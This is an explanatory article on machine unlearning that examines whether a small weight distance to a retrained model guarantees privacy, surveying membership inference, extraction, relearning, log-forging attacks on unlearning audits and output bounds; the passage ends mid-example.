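# Does closeness to a retrained model's weights guarantee that unlearned data cannot be recovered?

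## Machine unlearning, the retrained reference and the attacks that test it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. The term goes back to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 envisioned systems that could forget particular data completely and quickly. Much of the early work responded to European data protection law, which gives individuals a "right to be forgotten". As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a person may exercise this right after a company has already trained a model on the data. Deleting the stored file is then not enough, because the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs, may still carry traces of it.

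Suppose a clinic has trained a neural network on 20,000 photographs of skin lesions, and a former patient asks it to delete the three that came from her. Those three photographs are the *forget set*, and the other 19,997 are the *retain set*. The network trained on all 20,000 is the *original model*. If the clinic discards it and trains a new network from scratch on the retain set, the result is a *retrained model*. If the clinic instead edits the original model to try to approximate the network it would have had without her photographs, the result is an *unlearned model*.

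Retraining counts as *exact unlearning*, and so does any procedure that gives an equivalent result with less computation. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes one such procedure, due to Bourtoule and colleagues. The owner splits the training data into parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose part held the example. Even so, exact unlearning is expensive. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, which is too much to spend again to remove three photographs. *Approximate unlearning* instead starts from the original weights and changes them a little. One common method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the model's error on the forget set, the reverse of what training does. Another continues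 training on the retain set and relies on the forget set's influence fading. Most of these methods come with no proof that the influence is gone.

### Why retraining became the reference

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, call retraining the "undisputed baseline". The new training run never uses the patient's photographs, so they do not affect the new weights. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses a model retrained on the retain set as its "gold standard".

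Retraining also fixes how much forgetting to ask for. The clinic's retrained network may well classify the patient's lesions correctly, because it has learned from thousands of similar ones. An unlearned network that got them wrong would have overshot. Triantafillou and colleagues put it in terms of additional knowledge: unlearning in this sense should remove only what the model knows because it trained on the forget set. A score due to Feldman makes the idea exact. For an example $x$ with label $y$,

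$$\text{mem}(x)=\Pr[f(x)=y \mid f \text{ trained with } x]-\Pr[f(x)=y \mid f \text{ trained without } x].$$

A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, because no model would give that label without having been trained on that photograph. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, and deleting it should change little.

The same paper distinguishes this task, which it calls untraining, from removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as dangerous biological knowledge. When the goal is to remove a concept and the forget set holds only a sample of it, a model retrained on everything else will still learn the concept from the remaining examples, so it is a poor reference. The patient's request is untraining, so the retrained model is the natural reference.

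Training involves chance. The network starts from random weights and meets the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end in different places. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure, $D$ the full training data and $S$ the forget set. The procedure $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

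$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When both parameters are zero, the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. *Certified unlearning* means unlearning with a proof of this property for stated values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Such proofs are hard to get for the models people actually use. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in the survey *SoK*, note that many of them require a convex training objective, which neural networks lack, and that the newer proofs for neural networks usually depend on adding noise during further training.

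### Membership inference, extraction and relearning

Without a proof that unlearning worked, researchers test an unlearned model by attacking it. The most common attack is *membership inference*, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. If the clinic trained only on patients with melanoma, an attacker who already has a woman's photograph could learn her diagnosis by finding out that the photograph was in the training data.

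Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe membership inference as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to guess which it is. The simplest strategy uses the model's loss, a measure of its error on the example. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the example was part of that data.

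Average accuracy, the obvious score for an attack, can hide how much the attack exposes. Random guessing scores 50%. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Their average accuracy is the same, but Attack B is practically useless, while Attack A completely exposes one person in a thousand. They therefore recommend the *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*, which is the share of real members an attack catches when it may wrongly flag only, say, one non-member in a thousand. On their own image classifier, the loss attack had an average accuracy of 60% but caught no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

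Attack accuracy can also understate exposure, which is the dangerous error for someone who has asked for deletion. An average near 50% can hide a few people who are fully exposed. Carlini and colleagues built a stronger attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which treats each example separately. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without, records each model's loss on that example, and checks which group better fits the loss of the model under attack. At low false-positive rates, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still ranks it as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates as the usual way to assess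 such attacks. Unlearning researchers moved away from average-case attacks later. Hayes and colleagues found that these attacks, which were common in the field, had overstated the protection, and *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns that attack accuracy near 50% does not by itself prove successful unlearning.

*Extraction*, or *reconstruction*, recovers the content of training examples, and the attacker need not have the patient's photograph beforehand. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and extraction as a stronger attack. Someone who can extract the photograph from the network has, in nearly every case, also shown that it was in the training data. A model that resisted every possible membership attack would therefore resist extraction too, but resisting one particular membership attack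 does not show that a model resists extraction.

*Relearning* differs from both because the attacker changes the model. Further training, sometimes on very little data, may bring the forgotten material back. Zhang and colleagues test for this by moving an unlearned model's weights a bounded distance in whatever direction best restores its accuracy on the forgotten class. They call the forgetting "shallow" if a small move is enough. They also run the procedure on a retrained model, which is essential because any competent network will learn to recognise skin lesions if it is trained on them. Recovery counts against an unlearned model only if it happens sooner or goes further than in a retrained one.

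Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. Zhang and colleagues experimented with images altered to make them hard to learn from. They found that some unlearned models had become less accurate on the unaltered originals, which suggested forgetting, but membership inference against those originals worked as well as before or better.

### What the attacker holds

How much an attack can achieve depends on what the attacker can access. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can only query the final, unlearned model, but who knows the training and unlearning algorithms and can use them to train shadow models. They consider this limited access realistic because the owner releases the model only after unlearning is complete.

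An attacker with the weights can also inspect the network's internal activations, compute gradients, or train the network further. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies both this attacker and one who sees only outputs, but gives them access only to the unlearned model. The stated reason is that compliance normally requires the owner to take the original model offline immediately.

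Other researchers doubt that attackers will lose access to the original model. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that users who request deletion typically have access to the model both before and after it, and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also gives its attacker the outputs of both versions. If the clinic had published its weights, anybody who downloaded them before the request would still have them afterwards. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two models together reveal more than either alone. An approximate method that makes a small correction to remove an example moves the weights roughly along that example's gradient, the direction in which the example would push them during training. Subtracting one set of weights from the other therefore gives an estimate of that gradient, mixed with some contribution from the retain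 set. Known techniques can then search for an input that would have produced such a gradient, and the result may resemble the deleted photograph.

This third kind of access is hard to assess using weight distance. The distance compares the unlearned model with a retrained one and does not involve the original model, which this attacker has kept.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Naderloui and colleagues distinguish two questions that evaluations have often treated as one. The first, which they call "efficacy", is whether an attacker can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. The second, which they call "privacy leakage", is whether an attacker can tell that the patient's photograph was ever in the training data. They devise a separate game for each.

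In the efficacy game, the attacker sees a model's response to a target example and guesses whether the model trained on the example and then unlearned it, or never had the example and never went through unlearning. In the privacy game, both candidate models have gone through unlearning, and the attacker guesses whether the target was among the removed examples or was never in the training data. Suppose the clinic's unlearning procedure leaves every network a little underconfident about everything. The attacker then wins the efficacy game easily, but the underconfidence is no help in the privacy game because it is present in both cases. A model can therefore be plainly different from a retrained one and still reveal nothing about the patient. Naderloui and colleagues show an example of roughly this kind, a well-protected image whose unlearned and retrained responses were easy to tell apart,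 next to a vulnerable image that failed the privacy test.

Conversely, if the clinic does retrain from scratch, the attacker loses the efficacy game by construction. But nothing the clinic does afterwards can stop someone who kept a copy of the original network from running a membership attack on that copy.

Leakage from the final model alone can also be severe. Naderloui and colleagues tested their attack against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent. At a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 1%, the attack achieved at least 20% on two standard image datasets and up to 54% on short word sequences that a language model was supposed to have unlearned. They deliberately chose vulnerable examples, so these figures describe the people worst served by unlearning and are a poor guide to the typical person's risk.

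### From a small distance to a claim about privacy

Weight distance is in the first place a measure of resemblance to retraining. Write $\theta_u$ for the weights of the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ for those of a retrained model. The weight distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of numbers:

$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_r\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{r,i})^2}.$$

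To get from a small value of this quantity to the conclusion that nobody can recover the forgotten data, one needs an argument along the following lines:

1. There is a well-defined retrained model from which to take the distance.
2. Models with nearby weights leak about equally.
3. The retrained model leaks nothing about the forget set.
4. Therefore, an unlearned model at a small weight distance leaks next to nothing about the forget set.

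The argument looks valid, so any problem must lie in its premises, each of which can fail independently. If premise 1 fails, two honest auditors may measure the same unlearned network and report different distances. If premise 2 fails, the distance may be small and correctly measured, yet the remaining difference between the two models may be exactly what an attacker needs. Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook, but if it fails, an attacker can still find information about the unlearned data even when the distance is zero.

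Thudi and colleagues did the most to establish weight distance as a measure of unlearning. They named it "verification error" and proposed it as the metric to optimise because, under certain assumptions, a low value implies low values for a large class of other metrics. But it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to them. They noted that retraining twice from the same starting point can give different weights, which bears on premise 1, and they found no consistent relation between verification error and a membership-inference score, which bears on premise 2. They also remarked, in a parenthesis, that a model retrained without an example may still leak information about it.

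Later work has not always kept these reservations. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) lists membership inference on the unlearned model among its adversary's aims. In response, it bounds the norm of a difference between weights and treats the influence of the deleted data as gone within that bound. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) describes the usual interpretation of the metric, that greater similarity to the retrained model indicates success, and then criticises it.

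Unlearning toolkits also still include the metric. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) use it in *SUPREME*, a framework for comparing unlearning methods on image classifiers, and say that a smaller distance indicates better unlearning. In their own demonstration, however, methods with similar distances differed widely in how well they removed the ability to recognise deleted people. They deleted celebrities from a face classifier with six methods, and the average weight distances to the retrained model all fell between 31.5 and 32.3. On new photographs of the deleted celebrities, the retrained model's accuracy was zero. Two of the six methods also reduced accuracy to zero, while a third, at almost the same distance, left it at 89%. None of the six distances is close to zero, so the result leaves open what a very small distance would guarantee. Andreou and colleagues list privacy as a separate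 criterion with its own membership test, and they state that a small distance does not amount to legal verification that data has been erased.

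## What weight distance measures, and from which retrained model

Andreou and colleagues call their version of weight distance "layer-wise" and write it as a double sum. For a network with $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has $n_l$ weights, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\left(w_u^{l,i}-w_r^{l,i}\right)^2}.$$

The inner sum covers the weights in one layer, and the outer sum adds up the layers. Each weight is counted once, so the result is the ordinary Euclidean distance. A distance of 32 could come from small differences in every layer or a large difference in one.

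Weight distance also has no natural scale. Thudi and colleagues admitted in *Unrolling SGD* that they could say how far a method had reduced the distance, but not how small it needed to be. For example, when Andreou and colleagues deleted celebrities from a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, the method with the smallest distance (34) produced a model that still recognised 18% of new photographs of those celebrities. Another method, at a distance of 63, produced a model that recognised none of the photographs, the same as the retrained model.

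Before anyone can judge whether 34 is large or small, they have to decide which retrained model to measure from.

### Many retrained models

A random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of the photographs during training. If the clinic retrains twice with different seeds, it gets two different sets of weights. Both are retrained models, and either could equally serve as the reference.

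Fixing the seed removes much of this variation, but Thudi and colleagues attribute what remains to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to "auto-tuning", in which the software times several versions of an operation on the graphics processor (GPU) and picks the fastest. Different versions may add numbers in a different order. With auto-tuning off, Suliman and colleagues could reproduce training steps exactly on the same hardware, but not on a different model of GPU. The discrepancy in one step is tiny, but each step starts from the result of the last, so it can grow over a long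 run.

The formal definition of unlearning compares whole distributions of models, so it doesn't require choosing one reference model. Researchers usually compute weight distance to a single retrained model instead. If a network has a million weights, and each varies independently between retraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, two exact retrainings will typically lie about $0.01\times\sqrt{2\times 10^6}\approx 14.1$ apart. An auditor who required a distance below 12 would reject a model that the clinic had retrained from scratch, but would accept the average of many retrained models, which lies only about 10 from each of them even though training would almost never produce it.

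One remedy is to compare the unlearned model with the distribution of retrained models. Thudi and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Golatkar and colleagues, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Estimating the distribution requires retraining many times, which takes a lot of computation. In their own theory, Thudi and colleagues account for the order of the data by pairing each order the original run might have used with the same order minus the forgotten example. They then average the distance within each pair over all pairs. With $n$ examples and $m$ passes through the data, there are $(n!)^m$ possible orders, too many to compute this average in practice.

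Andreou and colleagues instead repeat the whole comparison with ten seeds. In one experiment, they removed a random 0.1% of the face photographs from a ResNet-18, another standard image classifier. The average distances for the five methods ranged from 37.7 to 42.1, but each method's standard deviation across seeds was about 8 or 9. If two methods were compared using a different seed for each, the difference in their distances would therefore mostly reflect the seeds.

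### Different weights, same function

Two networks can also lie far apart while computing exactly the same thing. Consider

$$f(x)=2\,\text{relu}(3x)+5\,\text{relu}(-x),$$

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This network has two hidden units. One multiplies the input by 3 and passes its result on with weight 2, and the other uses the weights −1 and 5. Listing the two input weights and then the two output weights gives (3, −1, 2, 5).

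Now swap the hidden units. The list becomes (−1, 3, 5, 2), and the function becomes $5\,\text{relu}(-x)+2\,\text{relu}(3x)$, which is the same sum in a different order. Both networks give 6 for an input of 1, 5 for an input of −1, and equal outputs for every other input. The distance between them is nevertheless

$$\sqrt{(3-(-1))^2+(-1-3)^2+(2-5)^2+(5-2)^2}=\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07.$$

A network whose four weights are all zero outputs 0 for every input. Its weight distance from the original is $\sqrt{39}\approx 6.24$, which is less than the distance between the original and an exact functional copy.

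Doubling the first hidden unit's input weight to 6 and halving its output weight to 1 also leaves the function unchanged, and moves the weights by $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so there is no upper limit on the weight distance between two networks that compute the same function. A layer of 100 hidden units can be reordered in 100! ways, roughly $10^{158}$, without changing the function. Maheri and colleagues use symmetries of this kind as a defence in WARP.

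Thudi and colleagues themselves used the permutation argument to show that identical outputs do not imply a small weight distance. A large distance is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has failed. This does not by itself undermine an argument from a small distance, but it helps explain why the choice of reference model matters so much. If two runs start from different random weights, nothing ties a hidden unit in one network to the same position in the other, so part of the distance between them may reflect only how each run ordered its units.

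### How far away was the original?

Researchers can reduce this arbitrary variation by giving the original and retrained models the same seed and, as far as possible, the same data order. But this can make a small distance too easy to achieve.

Suppose we remove one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images. Training usually averages gradients over a minibatch, a small group of examples, before each step. With minibatches of 128, one pass through the data takes 391 steps, and the removed image would have supplied one of the 128 gradients in only one of them. If everything else stays the same, the original model may already be close to the retrained one before any unlearning. But a small early difference can grow during training, so an evaluator has to check how far apart the two models are.

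Suppose the original lies 0.5 from the retrained model and an unlearning method brings the distance down to 0.4. Reported alone, 0.4 might sound impressive, yet the method has closed only a fifth of the gap. A "method" that returned the original untouched would score 0.5. A more informative figure is the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_u-\theta_r\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta_o-\theta_r\rVert_2},$$

where $\theta_o$ stands for the weights of the original model. Doing nothing gives a ratio of 1, and a method that makes matters worse gives more than 1. Without the denominator, a small distance may reflect an easy deletion request and say nothing about the method.

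Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, found that this concern applies to common practice. Evaluators usually pick the forget set at random and then compare how the unlearned and retrained models perform. With a random forget set, they report, the unlearned model is nearly always similar to the original, so it is unclear whether the method has unlearned anything or merely copied the original's weights. When they used larger forget sets, or chose training examples with a strong influence on the model, the unlearned model deviated significantly from the retrained one. They compared performance, but the same explanation applies to weight distance. Most randomly chosen examples resemble many others in the data, so removing them changes the model little, and a method can look successful without having done much.

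The face-recognition results of Andreou and colleagues, in which all six methods ended about 32 from the retrained model, also lack this baseline, because the table of distances omits the original model from which every method started. The original and retrained models shared a seed, but shuffling a smaller dataset with the same seed generally gives a different order, so the two training runs would have taken different steps. Plausibly, the original was itself about 32 away, and the six distances mainly reflect the gap between the two runs, with a small adjustment for each method's effect.

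### Unlearning error, a proxy that needs no retraining

Computing weight distance requires retraining the model first, and an owner who has a retrained model could use it instead of the unlearned one. Thudi and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that predicts the distance without retraining. They called this quantity *unlearning error*.

Their derivation starts from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, in which each step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on one minibatch. The size of the move depends on the learning rate, $\eta$. Let $w_0$ be the initial weights, $w_t$ the weights after $t$ steps, $x_i$ the minibatch at step $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. An approximate expansion around the initial weights gives

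$$w_t\approx w_0-\eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_0,x_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}f(i).$$

All the gradients in the first sum are evaluated at the initial weights, so each example contributes separately. To undo an example's contribution, the owner only needs to compute its gradient once and add back the right multiple. This is Thudi and colleagues' unlearning method, "single gradient unlearning".

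The terms $f(i)$ are harder to undo. They describe how earlier steps changed the gradients of later ones. If the patient's photograph shifted the weights at step 10, then every photograph after step 10 met a slightly different network and produced a slightly different gradient. Tracing all these knock-on effects could cost as much as training the model again when minibatches contain a single example. Thudi and colleagues therefore leave them in place and estimate their overall size:

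$$e=\eta^2\cdot\frac{\lVert w_t-w_0\rVert_2}{t}\cdot\sigma_{\text{avg}}\cdot\frac{t^2-t}{2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ measures the average curvature of the loss, or how quickly gradients change as the weights move. The norm in the formula is how far training moved the weights from their starting point, not the weight distance or the distance from the original model.

To test the proxy, Thudi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and recorded both unlearning error and weight distance during training. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.934 in a run that started from fresh weights and 0.967 in a run that started from a model already trained for 80 epochs (full passes through the data).

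These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Within each run, only the number of training steps varied, and both quantities rose with it, so they would correlate strongly even if they had little else in common. The reference model was also an unusually close match for the original, since it skipped only the run's first minibatch and then used the rest in the same order. In the run with prior training, the reference started from a checkpoint that had already trained on all the data for 80 epochs, so it had learned from the examples it was supposed to lack and was not a retrained model in the usual sense.

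Better evidence comes from comparing 160 training set-ups that differed in architecture, minibatch size, amount of training and other respects. Across these set-ups, the correlation between unlearning error and weight distance was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. Unlearning error therefore seems useful for ranking set-ups by how much weight distance they will leave, but it is a poor estimate of the distance itself. For a language model that classified film reviews, the unlearning error was 85.1, about twenty times the measured distance of 4.35. Under the strongest version of a training penalty that Thudi and colleagues designed to reduce unlearning error, the error was 2.57 and the distance was 0.48.

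A more serious limitation for a patient who has asked for deletion is that the formula does not refer to the forgotten example. The clinic would get the same unlearning error for a routine photograph that the network could easily do without as for a rare lesion that it had memorised. The error also falls if the network learns less. In one series of ResNet-18 runs, the strongest penalty cut the unlearning error from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy on new images fell from 77% to 35%.

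### Forging a retrained model

The weights alone may not show whether a model has been trained on the forget set at all. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raised this problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, and it is deeper than the problem of choosing among genuine retrained models.

Their argument concerns an owner who has to prove that unlearning took place. Suppose the clinic keeps a training log that records the weights after every step and the minibatch used in each. An auditor can check any step by loading the weights from before it, applying the recorded minibatch, and comparing the result with the next weights in the log. Because of rounding, the two will rarely match exactly, so the auditor accepts any discrepancy up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. (The paper calls this one-step discrepancy "verification error", the name that *Unrolling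 SGD* had given to the distance between final models.)

A dishonest clinic can now *forge* the log as follows:

1. Find every step whose minibatch contained one of the patient's photographs.
2. For each such step, draw photographs from the retain set and assemble many candidate minibatches from them.
3. Starting from the logged weights before the step, compute the update that each candidate would produce. Keep the candidate that comes closest to the logged weights after the step.
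4. Write that candidate into the log in place of the real minibatch, and leave all the recorded weights as they are.

If every substitution falls within the tolerance, the log is now a valid record of a training run on the retain set alone, and that run ends at exactly the original model's weights. The original therefore counts as its own "retrained model", at a weight distance of zero, even though the clinic has not changed any weights.

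This is a counterexample to the guarantee. If a small weight distance ensured that nobody could recover the forgotten data, a distance of zero would too. But the network is still the one that trained on the patient's photographs. The clinic's edit to its log did not change the network, so any attack that could detect or extract the photographs before the edit will work equally well afterwards.

Forging is possible because each update averages the gradients of a minibatch. An average over many examples tends to lie near the mean, so two large minibatches with no examples in common can produce similar updates. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the update from a single example and $b$ the size of the minibatch. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a minibatch's update lies $\varepsilon$ or more from the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. With $\sigma=0.01$, $b=1000$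 and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this bound is 0.1. The updates from two independent minibatches are then both within 0.001 of the mean, and so within 0.002 of each other, with probability at least $0.9^2=0.81$. Thudi and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole logs and prove that, as minibatches grow without limit, the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 for any tolerance above zero.

They also tried it on LeNet-5, a small network trained to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The error per forged step was below $10^{-4}$, and about $10^{-6}$ with minibatches of 1,000. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

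How much this proves depends on what "retrained" means. If it means having weights that some run on the retain set could have produced, forging meets the requirement trivially. But the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition of unlearning fixes a particular training procedure, including how it draws its minibatches. The forger picks minibatches after seeing the path the original run took, and an honest procedure drawing at random would almost never pick the same ones. Thudi and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the owner could change how the data are sampled until the distributions match as well, but the owner would then be using a different training procedure. They themselves conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that even a certified method needs an audit to confirm that the owner ran it.

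### How exact a forgery has to be

The forger also needs the auditor to accept some error. The auditor checks each step in the log starting from the recorded weights, and so never runs the forged minibatches from beginning to end. If someone did, the small errors could accumulate and produce a different final model. Whether the original model counts as "retrained" therefore depends on how much error the auditor tolerates, and critics of forging have focused on this tolerance.

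Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, set the tolerance at zero. They give conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same weights at a given step. These conditions take little computation to check on the recorded weights, and every checkpoint they sampled met them. Suliman and colleagues explain that Baluta and her co-authors justify the zero tolerance by arguing that computation is deterministic. A genuine log should reproduce exactly with the original seeds, software and hardware, so any discrepancy is a sign of dishonesty.

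Suliman and colleagues agree that this is possible and perhaps necessary for something like a medical model, but they consider it unrealistic as a general rule because the auditor may not have the original hardware. They would set the tolerance at the size of honest rounding error, and they criticise the inventors of forging for never measuring that error. Suliman, Kadhe and colleagues (2024) had already made the case in a workshop paper, *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think*. For the full study, they recorded training runs of four networks, recomputed each step ten times and noted the largest discrepancy. The table gives their results for a LeNet on MNIST, with the forging result of Thudi and colleagues for comparison.

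| Source of the one-step discrepancy | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Honest, same GPU, auto-tuning off | 0 |
| Honest, same GPU, auto-tuning on | $10^{-8}$ |
| Honest, different GPU, auto-tuning on | $10^{-7}$ |
| Honest, different GPU, auto-tuning off | $10^{-6}$ |
| Honest, lower-precision numbers (bfloat16) | up to $7\times10^{-5}$ |
| Forged, minibatches of 1,000 (Thudi and colleagues) | $10^{-6}$ |

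The proof that forging always succeeds with large enough minibatches is of little use at these tolerances. With $\sigma=0.01$ as before, the bound gives no guarantee for $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ until a minibatch contains more than $10^{12}$ examples. With smaller minibatches, a forger has to search for a forgery and may not find one.

When Suliman and colleagues ran the existing attacks themselves, the forgeries were usually easy to detect. Replacing every example in a minibatch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision, and about 100 times at bfloat16's lower precision. These errors are larger than the table's forged figure suggests, so the two groups' measurements do not fully agree. When they replaced only one example, which is closer to the patient's situation, the error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest level, depending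 on the example and the stage of training. With bfloat16 and minibatches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than honest error.

Suliman and colleagues found that the forging error followed the network's loss on the example being replaced. If the network already handled a photograph well, its loss and gradient were small, and another photograph with an equally small gradient could replace it without being detected. If the loss was high, as it tends to be early in training, the gradient was large and the attacks did not produce a good substitute. Because the photograph comes up once in every pass through the data, the clinic has to forge all of its appearances, including the early ones. This suggests that forging works best for photographs that contributed little to training, and that an unusual photograph, which the network is more likely to memorise, would be harder to hide.

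Auditors also have difficulty choosing the tolerance. In an example from the same study, an auditor measures honest error on one GPU and sets the tolerance at $10^{-8}$. An honest owner who trained on a different GPU could show discrepancies of up to $10^{-6}$ and fail the audit. Raising the tolerance to $10^{-6}$ lets the honest owner pass but also admits forgeries as close as those Thudi and colleagues reported.

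No one has ruled out better attacks either. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues show that exact forging amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. A solution must also be valid data, such as an image whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 255. They conjecture, but do not prove, that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds on forging within a positive error tolerance for SGD with minibatches, whether the forger replaces only the unwanted example or the entire minibatch. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic framework for proving that unlearning took place, covers both exact forgeries, where the error is zero, and approximate ones, where the error is small but positive. It treats resistance to forging as a separate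 requirement.

All of these defences examine the training process, so an auditor needs the log, the recorded weights and a way to recompute the steps, or a cryptographic proof that covers them. Weight distance uses only two sets of final weights, which are the same whether the log is honest or forged. If the clinic gives an auditor a "retrained model" and the auditor measures a distance of zero, the auditor learns nothing about the patient's photographs until someone establishes how the clinic produced that model.

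## When a small distance limits what any attack can learn

Suppose the clinic has retrained honestly, and an auditor finds only a small distance between the unlearned network and the retrained one. The case for safety then depends on premise 2, that models with nearby weights leak about equally. A version of this premise is true for outputs, in that nearby weights give nearby answers to any fixed query. The premise is false for an attacker who can read the weights, unless the owner has added random noise. With noise, the premise can be proved, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the distance relative to the noise.

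### From nearby weights to nearby outputs

A network's output on a fixed photograph changes continuously with its weights. Thudi and colleagues use this fact in *Unrolling SGD* to show that, as the weight distance shrinks to zero, the unlearned model's outputs on any finite set of inputs converge to those of the retrained model. They also give a rate. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output on input $x$ of a network with weights $\theta$. Near the retrained weights there is a number $K$, a *local Lipschitz constant*, such that

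$$\lVert f_{\theta_u}(x)-f_{\theta_r}(x)\rVert_2\le K\,\lVert\theta_u-\theta_r\rVert_2 .$$

Halving the weight distance halves the upper limit on the difference in outputs. For a finite set of photographs, the largest of their constants applies to every photograph.

The result is sound, but calculating a numerical limit requires knowing $K$, which can be large in a deep network because each later layer may amplify a change in an earlier one. For example, if each of ten layers multiplies its input by a single weight of 2, an input of 1 produces an output of 1,024. Raising one weight from 2 to 2.01 raises the output by 5.12. If all ten weights were 1 instead, raising one of them by 0.01 would raise the output by only 0.01. The weight distance is the same in both cases, but the effect differs by a factor of 512. The limit also covers only the inputs on the list, whereas an attacker may query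 the network with any input.

Even when $K$ is known, it bounds the effect of a weight change in the worst direction. For example, a linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$, so changing the weights by $\Delta w$ shifts the score by $\Delta w\cdot x$, which is at most $\lVert\Delta w\rVert_2\lVert x\rVert_2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and if each is 0.5, the norm of the image is $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx 27.7$. A weight change of norm 0.2 shifts the score by $0.2\times 27.7\approx 5.5$ if it points in the same direction as the image, but typically by only $5.5/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.1$ if its direction is random. If the score is the log-odds of melanoma, the aligned change can move the predicted probability from 50% to 99.6%, while the random one moves it to about 52%.

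Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, use the same inequality to certify decisions. They prove that if a linear classifier lies within distance $C$ of the retrained one, the two make the same yes-or-no decision on any input $z$ whose score exceeds $\lVert z\rVert_2\,C$ in absolute value. They also tested how much is lost by using only the distance. They took 21 successive states of a classifier with 3,073 inputs, built on top of a frozen language model, and tried to certify that its outputs on a fixed set of inputs stayed close to those of the retrained classifier. They could certify none of the 21 states using only a bound on the distance, but all of them when they also used an estimate of the error's direction.

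In unlearning, the worst direction for the remaining weight error is also a likely one. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of the example itself. If unlearning fails to undo part of the change that training on the patient's photograph made to the weights, the leftover will tend to point along that photograph. The score on her photograph may then shift nearly as far as the distance allows, while scores on unrelated photographs barely move. An auditor who checks average behaviour would see almost nothing, but a membership attack on her photograph would test the score that shifted.

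### Reading the forgotten data from the weights

An attacker who has the weights does not need any visible change in the outputs. Suppose that the retrained model has just two weights, $(0,0)$, that the forgotten example is the point $(30,40)$, and that unlearning has left a thousandth of it behind. The unlearned weights are $(0.03,0.04)$, and the weight distance is

$$\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05 .$$

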